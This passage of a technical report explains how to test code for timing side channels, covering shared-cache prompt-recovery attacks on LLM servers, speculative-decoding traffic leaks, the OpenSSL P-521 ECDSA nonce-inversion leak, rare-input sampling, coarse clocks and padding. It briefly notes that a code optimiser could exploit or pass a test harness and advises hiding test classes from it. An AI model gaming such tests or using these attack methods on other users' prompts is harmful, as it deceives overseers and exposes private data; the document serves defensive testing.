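*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) ran three published attacks on servers with a shared cache and no defence. Two measure the time until the reply starts. The third sends a batch of guesses and uses the order of the replies, because the server gives priority to requests with more text already in the cache. The table shows how often each attack recovered the hidden text within 10,000 guesses.

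| Model | One token, from timing | A name and a medical condition, from timing | One token, from reply order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8 billion | 6.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% |

A tester who uses the smallest model to save money would conclude that timing leaks very little information. The third attack works about as well on the small model as on the large one, but a harness that times one request at a time cannot detect it.

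These figures come from servers that the researchers controlled, processing one request at a time, which makes the attack easier. On commercial services, Gu and colleagues could confirm a guess about a whole prompt but could not extract an unknown prompt token by token. One wrong token spoils the recovery of all later ones, and each guess enters the cache, so repeating it may only detect the attacker's own earlier request. Attacks have improved since, and templates with a few private fields are easier targets than free text. It still seems fair to say that confirming a guess is a proven risk on real services, while full extraction has been proven mainly in the laboratory.

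Server conditions matter as much as the attack. In Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues' *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the timing difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster hardware. It almost vanished on a busy server, where queueing accounted for most of the delay. A test at peak load could therefore pass a service that leaks when traffic is light. Gu and colleagues found that model size had no clear effect on the timing difference in a commercial service, perhaps because providers run larger models on more hardware. This is another reason to test the real deployment instead of extrapolating from a smaller one.

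The surest defence is to give each user a separate cache, which cut the success rate of all three attacks in Yan and Zhang's experiments to 1% or less. But it raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on the 14-billion-parameter model. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured increases of 2% to 39%, depending on the model and how much text users had in common. The paper's system, SafeKV, keeps text private until automatic checks find nothing sensitive in it. CacheSolidarity ignores content, and stops other users from reusing the rest of a cached prompt once two users have shared its opening. Pennas and colleagues estimate that SafeKV and CacheSolidarity each leave 3% to 4% of prompts unprotected. Yan and Zhang keep the cache shared but delay replies when someone tries many continuations of the same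 sensitive opening, which kept every attack's success rate at 0.4% or less. In their test, the wait was about 150 milliseconds for an ordinary first request and about 418 for a request during an attack.

### Leaks that the harness does not measure

Even with the right inputs, a test harness can miss a leak by recording the wrong thing. Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. Easily guessed text therefore comes out several tokens at a time, and other text one token at a time. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) found that someone watching the encrypted traffic can follow this pattern from packet sizes. They trained a classifier to tell which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. At a temperature (the model's randomness setting)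 of 0.3, it was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. At a temperature of 1.0, it was right 24% to 99.6% of the time.

A harness that records only the total time of each reply discards this pattern. The remedy, padding every packet to a fixed size, removed nearly all of the attacker's accuracy but made the contents of each packet 230 times larger.

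An attacker may not need to time the victim's program. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, studied servers whose graphics processors are rented to different customers but share the machine's main memory. By timing reads of its own data, a program on one processor could estimate the length of replies from a language model on another, with a rank correlation of 0.99. If the model's refusals were shorter than its answers, the program could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy.

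This worked only while the model kept sending data to main memory. The leak did not show up in a production system whose transfers came in bursts, and even in favourable conditions the full attack failed on about a third of fresh runs. The leak appears in the *neighbour's* running time, so to find it the harness has to run a second program and time that one.

### Writing the coverage list

It is better to start a coverage list with the attacker than with the candidate's parameters, because starting with the parameters would have missed most of the leaks above. The tester lists everything an attacker can choose (inputs, their order and timing, a second account, a program on the same machine) and everything an attacker can observe (reply times, reply order, packet sizes, reported statistics). For each secret, the tester then finds two situations that the attacker would like to tell apart and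 makes them the two input classes.

| What the attacker can do | Situations to compare |
|---|---|
| Send altered ciphertexts to an RSA server and time the replies | The decrypted number begins with zeros, or it doesn't |
| Send prompts to a shared model and time the first token | Another user has sent the same opening, or nobody has |
| Watch a chatbot's encrypted traffic | The user asked one question, or a different one |
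| Run a program on a neighbouring graphics processor | The model refused a request, or answered it |

The two classes of inputs should match in everything the attacker already knows. If the prompts in one class are longer, for instance, a timing difference may reveal only their length, which the attacker already knew.

It also helps to confirm that the harness creates the condition, because otherwise a clean result may only mean that the condition never arose. Gu and colleagues first looked for caching with a single user in both roles, and tested for sharing between users only where they found caching. At DeepSeek they found no timing difference, but they knew that the requests had hit the cache because the service reported cached tokens.

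The tester should also combine conditions, because some leaks require two at once, such as a long prompt *and* a quiet server. Seven conditions with four settings each give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, too many to test fully. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every *pair* of settings, though they may miss a leak that needs three. Separate code paths also need separate tests, and Kario's fix for OpenSSL's ECDSA leak had to cover three code paths. To limit false alarms, the tester should divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests, and will need more measurements in each test to keep the same detection rate.

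When an optimiser writes the code, the tester should keep some of the input classes hidden from it. The optimiser's instructions can state the whole rule, for example that running time must not depend on the key for any message up to 16 kilobytes, without revealing which keys and lengths the harness uses. Every verdict the optimiser receives gives it some information about the hidden classes, so the tester should use them only on candidates that are otherwise ready for release, and replace a class once a candidate has failed on it.

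### Enforcing the tested range

The tester can also narrow what the program is allowed to do until it matches what the test covered. The simplest way is to ship exactly the binary that passed, only for the processors it passed on. A short wrapper can enforce the remaining limits while the program runs:

```
if cpu in tested_cpus and len(message) in tested_lengths:
    return candidate(key, message)
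return reference(key, message)
```

Here `reference` is a slower routine that the tester already trusts. Outside the tested range, users lose the speed gain but keep the protection.

Every condition the wrapper checks must depend only on public information. Suppose a candidate for RSA decryption has passed only for results that don't begin with zeros, and the wrapper sends all other results to the slower routine. The switch between routines would then reveal whether a result begins with zeros, which is what the Marvin attacker wants to know. If a candidate is safe only for some values of a secret, this kind of wrapper can't fix it, and the tester has to reject it.

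CacheSolidarity applies the same idea to changing conditions. Before deployment, it measures how much the times of cached and uncached requests overlap at each combination of load and prompt length. Once deployed, it switches its protection off only when the overlap for current conditions is above a limit set by the operator. If nobody has measured the current combination, the protection stays on. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, no attack succeeded when the limit was about 60% or higher.

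An attacker can influence the server's load, though not its processor model. A burst of requests could make the server look too busy to leak. Pennas and colleagues therefore base the decision on a window of recent requests instead of the latest one. They also keep the limit fixed, because an attacker could gradually shift one that adapted to traffic.

### The list can never be complete

One objection is that nobody can list every condition that might trigger a leak, and the history above supports it. Experts worked on RSA timing for decades before Kario's results. Before Song and colleagues described a leak between separate graphics processors through main memory, few testers would have thought to list one.

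Restricting the range answers part of this objection. For conditions on the list, the settings the test skipped no longer matter, because the program never runs the candidate with them. For conditions that nobody thought of, the protection depends on how the tester words the restriction. A rule against sharing a graphics processor with another customer would not have stopped the leak through main memory, but a rule requiring a machine with no other customers would have, even if its author had never heard of that leak. Testers should therefore define what is allowed, as narrowly as the deployment permits, instead of listing known dangers.

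Restrictions can't do the same for secret values, because a program has to accept every valid key. A 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and a test can try only a tiny fraction of them.

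## Finding leaks that occur only on rare inputs

Testing a tiny fraction of the possible keys is enough to detect a leak that affects a large share of them. If the leak affects very few keys, the harness may draw hundreds of inputs that trigger it and still pass the candidate, because averaging them with all the other inputs makes their effect too small to detect.

### How quickly the cost grows

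Suppose one input class repeats a fixed value that never triggers the leak. The other class uses random values, and a fraction p of them trigger a delay of δ. The delay raises the average of the random class by only pδ. Putting pδ in place of δ in the sample-size formula gives

n = 2σ²T²/(pδ)² = (1/p²) × 2σ²T²/δ².

The last factor is the number of measurements needed when every run in one class triggers the delay and no run in the other does. In this report, aimed sampling means choosing inputs to achieve this. A test that leaves the condition to chance needs 1/p² times as many measurements, where p is the fraction of inputs that meet the condition. That is 100 times as many if one input in ten meets it, and a million times as many if one in a thousand does.

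A tester can avoid many of these runs by recording which ones met the condition. The harness draws inputs at random and afterwards sorts the times by whether the condition was met. Of N runs, about pN fall into the rare class, so the standard error of that class's average is about σ/√(pN). The other class is so large that its error hardly matters. Reaching the threshold takes about σ²T²/(pδ²) runs in total, so the number of runs grows with 1/p instead of 1/p².

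Comparing deciles, as RTLF does, doesn't solve the problem. If a delay affects a fraction p of runs, at most that fraction can move from below the ninth decile to above it, however long the delay is. With p at 1 in 512, the ninth decile can rise no further than the 90.18th percentile of the undelayed times. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 nanoseconds, that limits the shift to 10 nanoseconds. A 300-nanosecond delay moves fewer runs past the ninth decile and shifts it by only 0.7 nanoseconds.

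dudect has a different difficulty with rare, long delays. Most of its comparisons discard the slowest runs as outliers, and those may be exactly the runs that contain the leak. Dunsche and colleagues' SILENT does better here if the tester includes a quantile near the top, such as the 99.9th percentile. When a long delay affects 1 in 512 runs, that percentile falls among the delayed runs in one class and among ordinary runs in the other. This works only if the delay is long enough to stand out from the noise.

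### One signature in 512

OpenSSL had a leak of this kind in ECDSA, a common method for signing messages. For each signature, the program picks a secret random number k, called the nonce, and computes

r = x-coordinate of kG, mod n

s = k⁻¹(H(m) + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key, H(m) is a hash of the message, and the curve point G and the number n are public. The inverted nonce, k⁻¹, is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod n. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the second equation for d. Partial information about many nonces can also be enough to find d. *Minerva*, by Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, describes a smart card whose signing time revealed how many bits each nonce had. They recovered its private key from 2,100 signatures in about 30 minutes.

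In OpenSSL, the leak came from the inverted nonce. The library stores a large number as a row of 64-bit words and, according to BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025), dropped any leading words that were zero. A number whose top word was zero was therefore stored in fewer words, which changed how long later steps took. *Timing side-channel in ECDSA signature computation* (Mraz, 2025) puts the difference at around 300 nanoseconds. How often this happens depends on the curve.

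| Curve | Length of the number | Words | Bits in the top word | Chance that the top word is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 256 bits | 4 | 64 | About 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| P-384 | 384 bits | 6 | 64 | About 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| P-521 | 521 bits | 9 | 9 | About 1 in 512 |

A 300-nanosecond difference that occurs only on rare inputs changes the average over all P-521 signatures by 0.6 nanoseconds. The next table assumes noise of 1,000 nanoseconds and a threshold of 4.5. The true noise depends on the machine, but a different value would scale all three rows by the same factor.

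| How the tester forms the classes | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| One class never has a zero top word, and the other is random | 118 million per class |
| All signatures are random, and the tester sorts them afterwards by the top word | 115,000 in total |
| One class always has a zero top word, and the other never does | 450 per class |

As before, these numbers give a detection rate of only about 50%.

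OpenSSL's developers rated the severity as low because an attacker would need access to the same machine or a very fast network connection to it. But the leak is still frequent enough to matter, since a server that makes a thousand P-521 signatures a second meets the condition about twice a second.

### Why earlier research had cleared OpenSSL

Jancar and colleagues tested OpenSSL 1.1.1d and listed it among the libraries they considered secure. The plots they published as an example of clean behaviour came from 500,000 signatures on P-256. The chance that any of those signatures had an inverted nonce with a zero top word is about 3 in 100 trillion, so no statistical method could have found this leak in those data.

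The same number of signatures on P-521 would have included about 977 with a zero top word. With the noise assumed above, that would give a t of about 9, but only if Jancar and colleagues had sorted the signatures by the *inverted* nonce. Their plots show signing time against properties of the nonce, such as its length. A short nonce is no more likely than a long one to have a short inverse, so sorting by the nonce averages out the leak. They warned that they had usually tested only one configuration of each library and a few curves.

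The inversion had also received less protection than other steps. In *Constant-time BIGNUM is bollocks*, a talk at the 2025 OpenSSL conference, Brumley names three places where ECDSA signing can leak: the multiplication kG, the inversion of the nonce k, and the multiplication by the private key. In 2011 Brumley contributed a patch to OpenSSL for the first. It adds n to k once or twice, which always gives a number of the same length and doesn't change kG.

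OpenSSL computed the inverse by raising the nonce to a fixed public power, using a routine that leaked the length of the secret result. According to a comment in the source code, the calculation didn't need the constant-time routine because the exponent was public. Mraz (2025), in *Fix timing side-channel in ECDSA signature computation*, replaced the routine with one that always returns a result of the same width, and corrected the comment.

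The repair to the inversion was the last of several. Kario, who reported the leak with George Pantelakis, lists three code paths that needed attention. One uses random nonces, one derives the nonce from the key and the message, and an older interface lets the calling program supply it. Mraz (2024) made the generation of both random and derived nonces constant-time in May 2024, eight months before the repair to the inversion. *Fixed typos in EVP_PKEY_decrypt.pod and RSA_public_encrypt.pod*, a log of changes, records this work.

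The leaks that Kario's team found on other processors depended on the length of the nonce itself. OpenSSL's *Minerva attack on power PC architecture* (2024) reports a leak on P-384 in a sample of 615 million signatures, and none on P-256 or P-521 in samples of similar size. On Arm processors, P-256 leaked instead. OpenSSL's *Minerva attack on ARM architecture* reports timing differences of about 1 to 3 nanoseconds on two chips and no detectable difference on a third.

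Engineers who tried to reproduce the POWER result did not find the leak at first. Their confidence intervals were 20 to 90 nanoseconds wide, compared with about 1 nanosecond in the original result. Narrowing an interval from 20 nanoseconds to 1 takes 400 times as many signatures, and the leak appeared once they had collected enough. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-27587 Detail*, marks the leak as disputed because OpenSSL's security policy excludes attacks that require access to the same machine.

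### When a condition never occurs in a test

If a random input meets a condition with probability p, the chance that N random inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if N random inputs never trigger the condition, a tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three.

For 210,000 measurements, each with a new random input, the limit is about 1 in 70,000. At that rate, a server handling a thousand requests a second could meet the condition about every 70 seconds.

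N is the number of random inputs, so repeated measurements of the same input don't add to it. In a dudect test with 210,000 measurements, about half repeat the fixed value, which doubles the limit to 2.9 in 100,000. The rule also applies only if users' inputs follow the same distribution as the test's. An attacker who can choose inputs may be able to trigger a condition every time, even if it is rare among random inputs.

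The t statistic can be low even when the condition occurs. In the same dudect test on OpenSSL's P-521 code, about 205 of the random signatures would have a zero top word, yet the expected t would be only 0.13. To apply the rule of three, the harness has to record directly whether each run met the condition.

### Choosing inputs by what happens inside the program

The most effective remedy is to define input classes by the intermediate values that the program computes. The Raccoon attack is an example. Versions of the TLS protocol up to 1.2 require a server to strip leading zero bytes from the secret it shares with a client through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The server then hashes the secret, which can take less time if the secret is a byte shorter. About 1 secret in 256 begins with a zero byte. Merget, Brinkmann and colleagues (2021), in *Raccoon Attack*, wrote a tool that calculated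 the secret in advance and alternated between connections with and without a leading zero byte. With 100 measurements of each kind, they missed the difference 10.4% of the time at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one class had instead contained random secrets, the test would have required 256² = 65,536 times as many measurements.

A tester can do the same for ECDSA. If the program derives its nonces from the key and the message, the tester can use a separate, trusted program to calculate the inverted nonce for many messages and keep those with a zero top word. Finding 450 takes about 230,000 messages, but the harness needs to time only the ones the tester keeps. The older interface makes this easier because the tester can supply any nonce, but a clean result there applies only to that code path. If the nonces are random, the tester has to sort the signatures afterwards, as Kario and Pantelakis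 did by signing random messages and using the private key to work out the nonce from each signature.

It is hard to know which intermediate values matter. For ECDSA, the tester's list should include the nonce, its inverse and the product of the private key and r. An optimiser may restructure the calculation and create intermediate values that no textbook mentions, so the tester has to update the list from the code of each new candidate.

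For each intermediate value, the tester should try the boundaries where a program is likely to change its behaviour, including zero, one, the largest value allowed, and values just above and below each multiple of the word length. Testers of Mozilla's cryptographic library found that a first repair had reduced a P-521 leak without removing it, and that running time still differed between 512-bit and 513-bit nonces. A 512-bit number fits in eight 64-bit words, but a 513-bit number needs nine. Boundary values take little effort to test, but they reveal only leaks at boundaries the tester expected.

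### Repeating inputs when the condition is unknown

An attacker has a similar problem to the tester's, because they can't see which secrets begin with a zero byte. In Merget and colleagues' calculation, the attacker gets around this by trying 55,000 different values, timing each one enough times to judge it separately, and measuring the promising ones again. This takes 22.34 million measurements and finds about 192 values that give a leading zero byte, enough to recover a secret protected by a 1,024-bit key exchange.

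A harness can use the same method without knowing which condition triggers the leak. For OpenSSL's P-521 leak, this works if each nonce is derived from the message, so that repeating a message repeats its nonce. By the rule of three, 1,536 random messages have a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the leak. If the harness times each message 225 times, in random order, the average for an affected message should differ from the overall average by 4.5 standard errors. The whole test takes about 346,000 measurements and finds the leak about 78% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A test that compares random messages with fixed ones needs 236 million measurements to find the leak half the time.

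This method fails if the condition depends on something the harness can't repeat, such as a nonce that the program generates anew for each signature. It also flags harmless differences, so the messages should match in everything that is public.

### Searching for unexecuted code

Coverage-guided search, also known as fuzzing, looks for inputs that make a program run code that earlier inputs did not reach. The tool records which parts of the program each input executes. When an input reaches a new part, the tool keeps it and tries small variations of it. This often finds rare branches much faster than random sampling.

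The tester can run the search on a copy of the candidate with recording added, then time the inputs it finds on the original binary, since recording affects running time. For each branch that depends on a secret, the tester can also define two input classes, one for each direction. Each class needs enough measurements, because executing a branch once is not enough to assess its timing.

Recording only which lines ran can miss leaks like the one in OpenSSL. A loop that runs eight times for a short number and nine times for a long one executes the same lines in both cases, so a tool must also count the repetitions to detect the difference. Even then, it can miss a single instruction whose duration depends on its operands, as in KyberSlash.

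If part of a candidate never runs during testing, the tester has no timing evidence about it and can reject the candidate for that reason alone. The optimiser can then remove the unexecuted code or supply an input that reaches it. This rule suits optimised code better than code written by people, because an optimiser can easily produce another version. Some unexecuted code is legitimate, though, such as the response to a hardware fault. The tester can trigger the fault artificially or require that code to be identical to the trusted version's.

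### Conditions too specific to sample

Suppose a program behaves differently only when a 64-bit part of its input has one particular value. A harness testing a million random inputs a second would hit that value about once every 585,000 years on average. If a test used 2 billion random inputs, as many as in each class of Kario's largest tests, and none triggered a given behaviour, the rule of three would only limit its frequency to below 1.5 in a billion. The behaviour in this example is another 28 billion times rarer than that limit.

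Whether such a condition matters depends on who controls the value. OpenSSL's leak is harmless on P-256 because nobody chooses the inverted nonce, so an attacker would have to wait as long as the tester for a zero top word. If the value comes from a message that an attacker can write, they may be able to trigger the condition on every request.

An optimiser rewarded for speed gains little by adding such a condition, because a shortcut that saves δ on a fraction p of inputs saves only pδ on average, the same small quantity that a test of averages fails to detect. The exception is a shortcut for a value that the harness uses when measuring speed, so those measurements should use fresh inputs too. Otherwise, a leak this specific is more likely to be deliberate or a side effect of a general-purpose routine.

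Coverage-guided search can sometimes find the value. If the program compares the input directly with an 8-byte value, a tool that splits the comparison into single bytes needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. But if the program first hashes or inverts the input, a small change to the input changes the whole result, so the tool can't keep the bytes it has already matched while it searches for the next one.

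Finding these conditions requires reading the code or using a tool that analyses it symbolically. A comparison with a 64-bit constant is as visible in the code as one that succeeds half the time. For example, in *Add initial support for non-minimal BIGNUMs* from BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, a developer concludes that OpenSSL's large numbers "cannot be constant-time" because they drop leading zeros. This conclusion follows from how the library stores numbers, so it applies to every curve and needs no measurements.

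BoringSSL had already stopped using these numbers for ECDSA in November 2017, which also reduced memory allocation overhead. Its developers fixed similar leaks in RSA in 2018 and told OpenSSL about their work that year, more than six years before OpenSSL fixed the inversion.

In October 2025, Brumley presented a timing attack on the code that BoringSSL uses to load keys. BoringSSL's developers replied on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) that they knew of no leaks when keys use the standard fixed-length encoding. However, some old software removed the leading zeros when it saved a key, which reveals the key's size. A test of key loading should therefore include keys that begin with zeros, both in the standard encoding and with the zeros removed.

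## Finding differences hidden by padding or a coarse clock

A test can use the right inputs and still pass a leaking candidate if the two classes produce readings it can't tell apart. A coarse clock may not register the difference, a random delay may hide it in noise, and padding may make every run take the same time. More measurements overcome random delay, and they also overcome a coarse clock if runs start at random moments. Padding is harder to judge because it can remove a leak, shrink it, or leave it somewhere the harness doesn't measure.

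### A clock that ticks too slowly

*Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, by Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, reports that all the major browsers made their clocks less precise after the first timing attacks from web pages. But a clock that advances once every 1,000 nanoseconds doesn't hide a leak of 10 nanoseconds, as long as the runs start at random moments between ticks.

Suppose the clock advances by R at each tick, and a run lasts D = kR + f, where k is a whole number and f is the remainder. The clock then ticks either k or k + 1 times during the run. If the run is equally likely to start at any moment between two ticks, the extra tick occurs with probability f/R, and the average reading is

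kR + R × (f/R) = D.

The clock is therefore correct on average, however coarse it is. Rounding does add noise, with a variance of R² × (f/R) × (1 − f/R). This is largest when f is half a tick, where it equals R²/4. With R at 1,000 nanoseconds, a leak of 10 nanoseconds and a threshold of 4.5, the sample-size formula gives

n = 2 × (1,000²/4) × 4.5² / 10² ≈ 101,000 measurements per class.

That is for a detection rate of 50%, and a rate of 90% takes about 167,000 measurements. On a machine whose own noise is 1,000 nanoseconds, the test would need 405,000 measurements even with a perfect clock, so the coarse clock increases the number needed by at most a quarter.

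Some harnesses wait for a clock tick before starting each run to get a cleaner reading, but this can hide a timing difference. The clock then rounds every duration down, so runs of 2,300 and 2,310 nanoseconds both read 2,000. More measurements won't separate them unless noise in the running time pushes some runs past the next tick.

With locked starts, rounding can also magnify a leak. On a clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds, runs of 2,995 and 3,005 nanoseconds read 2,000 and 3,000. For the same reason, a coarser clock sometimes reveals more than a finer one. Vasilikos and colleagues give an example in which two runs last 2 and 3 units. A clock that ticks every 2 units reads 2 for both, but one that ticks every 3 units reads 0 and 3. They prove that this can't happen for a program with fixed running times if the coarser tick is a whole multiple of the finer one. Since 1,500 isn't a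 whole multiple of 1,000, a tester with a 1,000-nanosecond clock can't assume that an observer with a 1,500-nanosecond clock would see less. It is safest to use the processor's finest counter.

If only a coarse clock is available, the tester can borrow a technique from attackers. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds and a short operation takes 10. The attacker starts the run on a tick, notes the elapsed time on the clock when the run ends, and then repeats the short operation until the next tick. If the clock showed 2,000 nanoseconds and 69 operations fitted in before the next tick, the run took about 3,000 − 690 = 2,310 nanoseconds. For a leak test, it is usually simpler to insert a random wait before each run, chosen without regard to the input class, and compare the classes' average times over many runs.

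Coarse readings also affect which statistics a tester should compare. Suppose a clock ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds, and two classes take 2,340 and 2,350 nanoseconds, starting at random moments. Then 34% of runs in the first class and 35% in the second read 3,000, and the rest read 2,000. All nine deciles are identical, so only a comparison of averages detects the difference. Dunsche and colleagues designed SILENT to handle readings with only a few distinct values, which RTLF cannot handle. Even so, a tester with a coarse clock should compare averages as well.

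### Random delay

A random delay that doesn't depend on the secret raises both classes' average times by the same amount, so it adds noise without changing the difference between them. A delay spread evenly between 0 and W adds a variance of W²/12. With W at 10,000 nanoseconds and other noise small enough to ignore, finding a 10-nanosecond leak takes about 3.4 million measurements per class. An observer who can send a thousand requests a second can collect these for both classes in under two hours. If W is ten times larger, the observer needs a hundred times as many measurements, but the average delay added for every user is also ten times longer.

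On an otherwise quiet machine, an observer could find the leak with a few hundred times fewer measurements by comparing the fastest runs in each class instead of the averages. The fastest of n runs exceeds the true minimum by only W/(n + 1) on average, which is about 1 nanosecond after 10,000 runs. A tester should also compare the fastest runs whenever a candidate's times look evenly spread over a range.

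Random delay also protects some programs much better than others. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tried to identify a program's secret input from its total running time. They counted an attempt as successful if the input was among the attacker's top three guesses. Random delay tuned to a graph-analysis program cut the success rate from 56.5% to 17%. With the same kind of delay, the success rate was still 41.5% for a web browser, whose running times differ more from one input to the next.

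### Holding every run until a fixed time

Padding to a fixed time P, by contrast, can make the difference in finishing times exactly zero. If no run takes longer than P and every result is held until P, the finishing time is the same for every secret, so a leak test that finds no difference is correct.

The first difficulty is choosing P. Dantas, Gay and colleagues point out in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* that a program's worst-case running time is usually unknown, and that an ordinary computer may have no clear limit because the operating system can interrupt a run at any point. Any run that takes longer than P finishes at its own, unpadded time. Suppose 0.1% of runs overrun in one class and 0.2% in the other. The median, the deciles and almost every individual reading are identical, but about 61,000 runs per class are enough to detect the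 difference in overrun rates. A harness should therefore count overruns separately for each class.

Padded code may also not release its result at exactly the intended moment. Dantas and colleagues padded an RSA calculation in Java so that two different keys should have produced the same finishing time, but results came out within a window after that time. Padding reduced what one run revealed about which key was in use from about 0.48 bits, out of a possible 1 bit, to between 0.06 and 0.10 bits. An observer who can repeat the measurement can still tell the keys apart. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations on several processors. One of their defences against a leak in OpenSSL was to deliver a server's replies at fixed times, which was highly effective on older processors and less so on modern ones.

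Even perfect padding hides only the finishing time. The amount of work the program does before the wait still varies, and Wei and colleagues list several ways to detect when the work stops, including competition for the processor and caches, traffic on the memory bus and power consumption.

Throughput can also reveal the difference. Suppose a server with one processor core needs 1.0 milliseconds of work for one kind of request and 1.2 for another. It holds each reply until 5 milliseconds after the request arrived, and works on other requests in the meantime. A test that sends one request at a time measures 5 milliseconds for both kinds. If an observer sends 900 evenly spaced requests a second, the first kind keeps the core busy 90% of the time and every reply is on time. The second kind needs 108% of the core's time, so a queue builds up and replies start to miss the deadline after about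 50 milliseconds.

### Several finishing times instead of one

Padding everything to the worst-case time is slow. In 2009, Köpf and Dürmuth proposed a compromise called bucketing, which allows a few fixed finishing times and holds each result until the next of those times.

How much this leaks depends heavily on whether an attacker can choose the inputs. Cryptographic libraries often blind their inputs, as in RSA decryption, so an attacker can't steer individual runs. The order of the runs then carries no information, and the attacker learns only how many of them landed in each bucket. There are C(n + B − 1, n) ways to distribute n runs among B buckets, so the leak is at most

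log₂ C(n + B − 1, n) bits.

With one bucket this is zero. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) tightened the earlier limit on leakage and proved that a public-key system that is secure in the standard sense remains so under timing attacks if it uses both blinding and bucketing. Dantas and colleagues consider a program with 512 possible running times and a 512-bit key. After 153 measurements, the limit is 512 bits without bucketing, which is no guarantee, and 14 bits with three buckets. A million measurements would raise the three-bucket limit only to 39 bits.

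These figures assume exact release times. When Dantas and colleagues used four buckets in practice, they observed between 846 and 3,737 distinct finishing times instead of four. With that many, the formula's upper limit on the leak is over 9,000 bits after about 524,000 measurements, which is more than the 1,024 bits in the key. The real leak was probably far smaller, but the formula no longer guaranteed that any of the key would stay secret.

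If attackers can choose inputs freely, two buckets may be enough to leak the whole secret. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, describe a program that takes a position from the user and finishes early or late depending on the secret bit at that position. An attacker can recover a 256-bit secret in 256 requests. The eight-character password check that stops at the first wrong character is a milder case. If it can finish only after four steps or after eight, an attacker has to guess four characters at a time, which takes at most 2 × 36⁴, or about 3.4 million, attempts. The maximum would be 288 without bucketing and about 2.8 trillion without any timing leak.

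Terauchi and Antonopoulos show that bucketing is enough when the program's ordinary output is secure and its running time may depend on the secret but not on anything the attacker supplies. A tester can check the timing condition by holding the secret fixed and varying the public input. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives an example where the timing condition fails. The secrets fall into ten groups that an observer can tell apart by timing. Using two buckets appears to reduce these to two groups, but an observer who sees how the time changes with the public input can still distinguish at least seven.

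*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes predictive mitigation, which adjusts finishing times as it goes. A separate mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it on that schedule. While the predictions hold, an observer learns nothing new from the timing. When an output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for instance by doubling the predicted time.

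This limits the leak because a mitigator whose first prediction is q can double it only about log₂(T/q) times in a total time T. Recording when each miss occurred takes at most about log₂(T/q) bits, so the total leak is at most about (log₂(T/q))² bits. With a first prediction of 1 millisecond, that is about 700 bits in a day and 1,200 in a year. Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, report a limit of 850 bits over 100,000 requests, with response time increased by about 30%.

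Such limits grow slowly, but 700 bits is almost three times the length of a 256-bit key. The limit alone therefore doesn't show that a key is safe, although an attacker would rarely get anywhere near 700 bits.

A low average leak also doesn't protect every secret. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with the Chrome browser, predictive mitigation cut the attacker's average success rate at identifying a website to 10.7%, but the attacker still identified close to 9% of the sites more than 90% of the time. The worst cases lay near the point where the mitigator doubles its prediction. A page that takes slightly less than the predicted time and one that takes slightly more get very different padded times, much like the runs of 2,995 and 3,005 nanoseconds on the coarse clock. A test of padded code should therefore report the result for the worst pair of input classes as well as the average, and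 include inputs with running times on both sides of each boundary.

### Who does the padding

All these schemes assume that something other than the program enforces the delay. When an optimiser writes the code, whether that assumption holds matters more than the choice of scheme. The tester can verify a trusted padding component outside the candidate once and rely on it for every candidate. But if the candidate pads itself, the tester knows only that the times were equal on one machine, with one clock and one level of load.

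Self-padding can fail without any intent to deceive. If one path through the code takes 100 cycles and the other takes 80 plus a loop that wastes 20, the timing difference returns on a processor that runs the loop faster. A compiler may also delete the loop, because it has no effect on the output. The secret-dependent branch also remains visible in the code.

External padding can be quite short:

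```
deadline = now() + P
result = run_until(deadline, candidate, key, message)
if result is None:
    retire(candidate)
    result = reference(key, message)
    deadline = deadline + Q
wait_until(deadline)
return result
```

P is the time allowed for the candidate, and Q is enough time for the trusted constant-time routine. The wrapper has to run where the candidate can't alter it, such as in a separate process. To check the wrapper, the tester replaces the candidate with a dummy with an adjustable running time, and confirms that the release time stays the same from the shortest run to the longest.

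Retiring the candidate after its first overrun limits what overruns can reveal. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to the small USB tokens that people use as a second factor when logging in. A token might contain a backdoor, so the browser checks every message the token sends. A malicious token could still leak information by refusing to answer at a chosen moment. If the user discards the token after the first failure, the token reveals only which of N logins failed, if any, which amounts to log₂(N + 1) bits. The same formula gives about 20 bits for a wrapper that has handled a million requests.

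True2F also suggests external padding as a partial defence against a malicious token, which could send secrets to a website by varying its response time. The protocol's security guarantees do not cover this leak. The browser would hold every response until a fixed time, such as five seconds, had passed. The token needs only 57 milliseconds for a login, so an honest one would almost never overrun. Dauterman and colleagues did not test this defence.

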